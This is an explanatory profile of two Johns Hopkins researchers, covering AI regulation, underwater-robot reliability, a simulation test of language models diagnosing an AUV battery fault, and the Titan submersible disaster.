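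This kind of audit depends on the rules it checks against. If a state has no rule about testing updates, a car could pass the third check with an untested update. Dahbura has not said publicly what such rules should contain. When the podcast's hosts asked how to regulate without going too far, he said he didn't have the answer.

### Bans, personal data and deception

Dahbura does not want blanket bans on whole technologies. In 2023 he worried that the European Union was about to ban some uses of AI outright, and he mentioned Baltimore's ban on facial recognition. Cameras that identify faces in a crowd can be used for surveillance, but they can also find someone who needs medical help. He suggested that technology could often hide the parts of the data that are open to abuse and keep the useful parts. He saw advantages and disadvantages in both Europe's early regulation and the American habit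 of fixing problems later.

His research gives him a reason to be careful about bans. He has simulated how COVID spreads through a community, using data from companies on how people move. Without that data the simulations would not have been realistic, but someone else could use the same data to track people.

Dahbura warned that a foreign government can use location data from that kind of tracking to learn who works in critical infrastructure, such as banks, food manufacturers and power plants, and who lives with or sits near those workers. Spies can then pick a few targets out of millions and write each one a convincing email. He imagined a message from an "Uncle Harry" with details of a family vacation and links to the photographs. He also warned that information can become dangerous later, for example when a state makes abortion a crime.

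He has fewer remedies for these problems. He wants the US to cut off the flow of personal data to China, schools to teach children about privacy, and funding agencies to support research on detecting deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images).

He compared hackers to burglars, most of whom skip a house with a good alarm, so defending most targets adequately should make them move on. This works less well against the spies he described, who choose their targets in advance. It may also push ordinary criminals toward organizations that can least afford protection, and he expects there to be many such organizations.

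Dahbura has since written for people who run such organizations. Javad Abed's online CV lists "Strengthening Cybersecurity Readiness in the Age of AI", an article he wrote with Dahbura and X. Li in 2025. It is a four-page guide for executives in the magazine *IT Professional*. Abed teaches information systems at Johns Hopkins's business school and is the magazine's cybersecurity editor.

### Comments on the AI race in 2025

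In February 2025 Dahbura spoke to The National Desk, a US news program, for an article on whether the US should work with China to make AI safe. The Institute for Assured Autonomy quoted him as calling the situation "an arms race of sorts" because AI can be transformative. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released its r1 model. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, r1 matched recent American reasoning models and led many people to call for the US government to ensure it won the race.

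The quotation describes a competition and doesn't show whether Dahbura favored working with China. His remarks in 2023 suggest he would have doubts. He recalled an Obama-era agreement under which China was to stop hacking companies to steal their secrets, and guessed that it had lasted three weeks at most. He then told the fable of the scorpion that stings the frog carrying it across a river, although both will drown. If he sees China's government that way, he would not expect a shared interest in safe AI to be enough to make an agreement hold. But he was talking about espionage, and he may think differently about AI accidents, which neither country wants.

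Dahbura spoke to The National Desk again in July 2025, after the White House released its *AI Action Plan* for winning the AI race. The plan's three pillars are faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) counts more than 90 federal policies in the plan and emphasizes its proposals to remove regulations and build data centers quickly.

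The institute reported that Dahbura had discussed the need for safety guardrails on new uses of AI, but it didn't list any. In a 2023 interview, he used "guardrails" to mean software that limits what a learned model can do. Companies can add such software under the White House plan without any new law. But he also said in the interview that AI needs "a fair amount of regulation", because he doubted that every company would take such care on its own. That view is harder to reconcile with the plan's cuts to regulation.

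## Jim Bellingham: lessons from robots at sea

Jim Bellingham has spent more than 30 years building robots for places where nobody can reach them. He accepts that some robots will be lost, but he thinks engineers should remove the preventable causes of a catastrophe. He also wants simple, predictable software to check an AI's critical decisions.

### From physics to marine robots

Bellingham earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in physics at MIT, where he founded the Autonomous Underwater Vehicles Laboratory. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is a robot submarine that runs without a pilot or a control cable. The Navy liked the laboratory's vehicles and began asking for more. In *No Wi‑Fi Underwater, Still Plenty Of Drama*, a podcast interview from Cross Word Books, Bellingham says the Navy pressed him to start a company because researchers want to build the next vehicle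 rather than more copies of the last one.

Bellingham and a friend founded Bluefin Robotics, which now belongs to General Dynamics. He says he learned there that an invention is only part of a reliable product, which also needs people who understand manufacturing, service and finance.

According to Johns Hopkins APL, he then held leadership roles at the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) in California, which used fleets of AUVs to observe and predict ocean conditions. In 2014 he became founding director of the Consortium for Marine Robotics at Woods Hole, where LaPointe had done part of her doctoral research. He started a program there on long-range AUVs for responding to Arctic oil spills. He has led two dozen AUV expeditions. The National Academy of Engineering inducted him in October 2021, a few months after he came to Johns Hopkins.

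### Why an AUV is hard to assure

Seawater conducts electricity and blocks radio waves, so operators can't watch or steer an AUV under water as they would a drone. Sound travels better, but Zhang, Ryan and colleagues (2021) explain in *A system of coordinated autonomous robots for Lagrangian studies of microbes* that acoustic signals use a lot of energy, carry little data and typically reach only a few kilometers with commercial equipment.

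A cable connected each early underwater robot to a ship, supplying power and letting people see what the robot saw. The ship and its crew cost far more than the robot, so engineers wanted to get rid of the cable. Bellingham remembers a colleague, Dick Blidberg, making buttons that read "cut the tether". But without the cable, operators could no longer correct a mistake during a dive.

Energy is scarce too. A vehicle that tends to sink or float wastes power holding its depth, so engineers try to balance it exactly. If they can't, Bellingham would rather it were slightly too light, so that it floats back to the surface if it fails.

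A single fault can end a mission or cause the loss of the vehicle. Thrusters are especially prone to failure, according to *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes* (2026), because they are exposed to corrosion, marine growth and debris.

Bellingham's story about the search for the missing Malaysian airliner MH370 shows how a simple safeguard can help. Bluefin sent an AUV that it was still testing before delivery to a customer. The water was half a mile deeper than the chart indicated, and deeper than the vehicle was rated for. The vehicle's safety software brought it back to the surface because it was approaching its depth limit, a check that didn't depend on the chart being right.

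The engineers then decided the vehicle had enough safety margin to go to the bottom anyway, and sent it down. They had a real vehicle, a known rating and nobody on board. Still, an operating envelope protects a machine only to the extent that the people in charge stay within it or have good evidence for going beyond it.

### Following microbes off Hawaii

Many ocean microbes die when isolated in a petri dish, so Bellingham worked with microbiologists to bring laboratory instruments to them in the ocean. He developed long-endurance AUVs that could carry MBARI's Environmental Sample Processor, an instrument that filters seawater and collects DNA or RNA.

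Zhang and colleagues, including Bellingham, used these vehicles north of Hawaii in March and April 2018 to follow a community of microbes living about 100 meters down, in the layer of water with the most chlorophyll. Satellites can't observe that deep. The layer also drifts with the current and can move up or down by as much as 36 meters in four hours, so an instrument at a fixed depth would soon leave it.

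The team used three robots:

- Aku, an AUV with the sampling instrument, drifted with the microbes.
- Opah, a second AUV, circled up and down nearby to measure the surrounding water.
- Mola, a surface vehicle, tracked Aku by sound and passed its position to a ship by satellite, so that people could intervene if necessary.

Aku first dived to 260 meters to find the temperature at which chlorophyll peaked. It then followed water of that temperature for several days at a time without surfacing, rising when the water was too cool and descending when it was too warm. It stayed within 0.15°C of its target 98.4% of the time and took 64 samples from the layer over two deployments, mostly at three-hour intervals.

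Aku tracked temperature as a stand-in for the microbes, so it would have followed the wrong water if the two had separated. Opah's measurements offered a check, but for the first day and a half Opah failed to track Aku steadily and strayed too far away. Its data then seemed to show that Aku had left the layer, but Aku's own temperature record showed that it hadn't. As in Dahbura's work on faulty computers, the engineers couldn't assume that the unit doing the checking was the reliable one.

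The same kind of technology had already proved useful after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, when MBARI sent an older AUV, Dorado, to look for oil deep in the Gulf of Mexico. Dorado used water samplers that MBARI had developed mainly for studying plankton. Bellingham recalls that responders had to decide whether to add chemicals to break up the oil, without knowing whether doing so would make things worse. He thinks scientists should research such questions before an accident, when there is still time to use the results.

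### Testing language models on an unplanned fault

Near Hawaii, people could intervene through Mola. Under Arctic ice, a vehicle may have no such link and has to handle its own faults. Its control software contains responses to the faults its designers foresaw. Other software can detect that the vehicle is behaving strangely, but can't work out why or what to do about it. In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, Halba, Cooper and Bellingham (2026) tested whether a language model could do both.

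In their design, ordinary software keeps control of the vehicle and runs the language model only after an alarm. This saves energy, since even a small model can more than double the idle power use of a very efficient AUV. The model receives sensor readings and a description of the symptom. It ranks possible causes, chooses whether to continue or abort, and writes a new mission file, which ordinary software checks before the vehicle runs it.

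The fault in the experiment resembled a real one, in which a battery slid forward inside an MBARI vehicle and tipped its nose down by more than 30 degrees. If nothing corrects the tilt, the vehicle settles at an angle whose tangent is the forward shift in its center of gravity divided by the normal vertical distance between its centers of gravity and buoyancy. If the shift equals that distance, the nose points 45 degrees down.

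The elevator, a movable tail fin, can push the nose back up, but its force grows roughly with the square of the vehicle's speed. In the simulation, it could offset a shift of up to 4 centimeters during the descent but only 2.4 centimeters at the slower cruising speed. The team therefore tested a 0.5-centimeter shift, which the elevator could always offset, and a 5-centimeter shift, which it never could. The right decision was to continue after the small shift and abort after the large one.

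They ran 480 trials with four models. GPT-5.5 was a frontier model that the vehicle could not have carried, and the other three were small enough to run locally. Each model got three versions of the prompt, with different amounts of engineering guidance.

| Model | True cause among its top three | Continued after small shift (cruise / descent) | Aborted after large shift (cruise / descent) |
|---|---|---|---|
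| GPT-5.5 | 85–90% | 93% / 90% | 100% / 33% |
| Nemotron Nano 12B | 60–78% | 3% / 7% | 97% / 83% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30–42% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 10–28% | 53% / 27% | 93% / 80% |

Nemotron was the best of the small models at finding the cause, but it made the right decision in only 48% of its trials. Always aborting would have scored 50%. Gemma did this, so its perfect record on the large shift is no reason to trust it.

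GPT-5.5 did best overall, at 79%, but nearly all its errors with the large shift would be more serious than a needless abort. During descent, it failed to abort in two thirds of the trials in which the elevator could no longer control the vehicle. A descending vehicle is supposed to point down and get deeper, which partly hides the fault. Aborting isn't always safe either, because the vehicle does it by dropping a weight and floating up, and under ice it would have no open surface to reach.

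The weaker models often gave the elevator as the cause, even though the readings showed it was moving as commanded. More calculation didn't help once a model's diagnosis was wrong. The trials also did not establish that extra engineering guidance improved diagnosis.

Halba and colleagues conclude that ordinary software should calculate things like whether the elevator is responding to commands and how much control remains, and should check critical decisions. It should also put the vehicle in a safe state while the model works. The slowest model typically took about four minutes to answer, long enough for a vehicle cruising with its nose 30 degrees down to descend about 140 meters.

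The experiment tested one kind of fault on one simulated vehicle, and each model had to answer without tools or a second attempt, so the percentages could change a lot under other conditions. The experiment makes a stronger case for repeated trials, because anyone who saw GPT-5.5 succeed once could easily have missed its failures during descent.

### Bringing separate fields together

When he joined the institute in May 2021, Bellingham said AI and autonomous systems were moving from the laboratory into everyday use "at an accelerating rate". He called developing tools to make them reliable and safe a critical challenge that spans technology, policy and ethics. He also wanted to build a community of organizations and experts around that challenge.

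That November he told Johns Hopkins APL that colleagues across the university had many different ways of looking at autonomy and needed to work together more effectively. Some were interested in using it to help people who have trouble getting around or live in places with little access to healthy food. His own work is a good example of such collaboration, since microbiologists who knew what they needed to learn about the microbes relied on engineers who knew how to keep a robot among them.

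The institute has since worked with people outside engineering. Its 2025 Bluesky posts describe a joint seminar series with the university's Berman Institute of Bioethics and a meeting of universities on responsible AI. It also funded a project on how artificial agents could act with concern for others. These activities fit Bellingham's aim, though they don't show whether the discussions changed how anyone builds machines.

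### The AI safety consortium

In March 2024, Johns Hopkins joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the Department of Commerce had set up so that companies, universities and government could develop shared standards for AI safety. Its more than 200 members were to work on issues including testing, bias and ethics.

Bellingham told Johns Hopkins APL that the university's researchers understood the potential and the risks of AI from their work on medical devices, self-driving cars and transportation. He welcomed the consortium as a chance to bring together groups within Johns Hopkins. He said the goal was AI that supports "a safer, more prosperous and more equitable society".

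FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the government renamed the consortium's parent, the AI Safety Institute, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) renamed the consortium itself the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026. The consortium will now focus on measuring AI, encouraging innovation and getting more people to use AI, including systems developed in the US.

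Some of the earlier work continues. One of six task groups will draft standards for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. Such testing is close to what Johns Hopkins means by assurance. Other groups will work on evaluation methods, documentation, and chemical and biological security.

NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume in earnest in August 2026, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement, and NIST doesn't say there whether Johns Hopkins has signed. The amendment also limits what members can say about the consortium to a set statement, and Bellingham's hopes for a more equitable society would go beyond it.

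### What happened to Titan

Titan was a submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. It imploded in June 2023, killing all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, who led OceanGate, the company that owned it. The U.S. Coast Guard's Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation began work that month and published its report in August 2025.

The Coast Guard concluded that the disaster was preventable. According to the Associated Press's *Titan submersible disaster that killed 5 on way to Titanic ruins* (2025), investigators found the vessel's design, certification, maintenance and inspection inadequate. They also described a "toxic workplace culture" at OceanGate.

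Bellingham explained the design problem to Cross Word Books. A submersible's hull has to be lighter than the water it displaces to carry batteries and passengers and still float. A steel hull built for depths of around 1,000 meters is too heavy, and the Titanic lies at about 4,000. OceanGate wanted room for several people in a vessel small enough to launch from a ship, so it used carbon fiber set in epoxy.

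Carbon fiber is very strong when pulled, but deep water compresses it, and the fibers then depend on the epoxy to hold them straight. Bellingham had tested carbon-fiber hulls for a company that wanted to build a robot, and many of them collapsed into dust and shrapnel. He also criticized OceanGate for storing Titan in wet conditions over the winter. Water can soak into the material and damage it by freezing and thawing, much as it makes potholes in a road. Titan failed on what he called its first deep dive after that storage.

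In 2018, 38 experts wrote to OceanGate with concerns about Titan's safety, according to Scientific American's *What Safety Features Should Subs like the Titan Be Equipped With?*. The company fired an employee, David Lochridge, after he objected to diving without first testing the hull for hidden damage. Bellingham says Rush avoided the organizations that certify underwater vehicles because he thought they were too conservative and would slow him down.

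The Coast Guard also blamed the lack of a domestic and international framework for submersibles. This is compatible with Bellingham's view that the maritime industry has good safety processes, because the processes existed but OceanGate was able to avoid them.

### Which lessons apply to autonomous systems

In September 2025 the institute quoted Bellingham's comment on the report: "If something catastrophic happens, it should be because it wasn't preventable." In other words, engineers and regulators should already have dealt with the causes they could reasonably have found and fixed.

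Titan is an easy case for this principle because experts had warned about it years earlier. Dahbura's strange road accidents are harder because nobody may have thought of the situation beforehand. But engineers can foresee that something unexpected will happen and give the machine a safe response, as Bluefin did for its AUV in the MH370 search.

Any company building autonomous systems can repeat OceanGate's mistakes by dismissing outside reviewers as slow or committing its whole business to a technology before testing it properly. Titan had acoustic and strain sensors, whose layout is among the Coast Guard's exhibits. Like LaPointe's monitors, such sensors only help if someone acts on what they detect.

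The technical lessons are more limited because Titan's hull failed physically and no AI was making the vessel's decisions. Engineers can test hulls to the point of collapse in a pressure tank, and they know what to look for. But learned software can fail even when every part is intact, as in LaPointe's Arctic example.

The precautions a vehicle needs also depend on whether it carries people. Bellingham says one attraction of robots is that "we can cut corners" without killing anyone if something goes wrong. Losing an empty AUV is usually expensive rather than catastrophic. By the same reasoning, a driverless bus is a robot but needs precautions more like those for a crewed submersible such as Titan than those for an AUV.

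### The 2025 book

Bellingham and Claudia Geib published *How Are Marine Robots Shaping Our Future?* in August 2025. He told Cross Word Books that the book has a lot about the tension between going fast and acting responsibly, and gave OceanGate as an example. He sees a similar tension in how people treat the ocean. He also discussed accountability, regulation and trust in autonomous systems in *Ocean Ops, Unmanned*, a Before the Tipping Point podcast episode on marine robots and fish farming.

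He hopes for an ocean full of robots that observe it without leaving equipment behind and eventually run simple experiments. Scientists could then predict how marine life will respond to warmer or more acidic water, instead of extrapolating from a few measurements. People have mapped only about 26% of the seafloor with modern methods, according to the figure he discussed in the interview, and have seen far less of it on camera.

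The book also looks at oceans beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus. Marine Technology News' *James Bellingham Introduces New Book on How Marine Robots Shape Our Future* (2025) raises the question of what people owe to worlds their robots might alter. A robot in one of those oceans would be much harder to assure than one under Arctic ice, because a radio signal from Europa takes at least half an hour to reach Earth and nobody could retrieve the robot if it failed.
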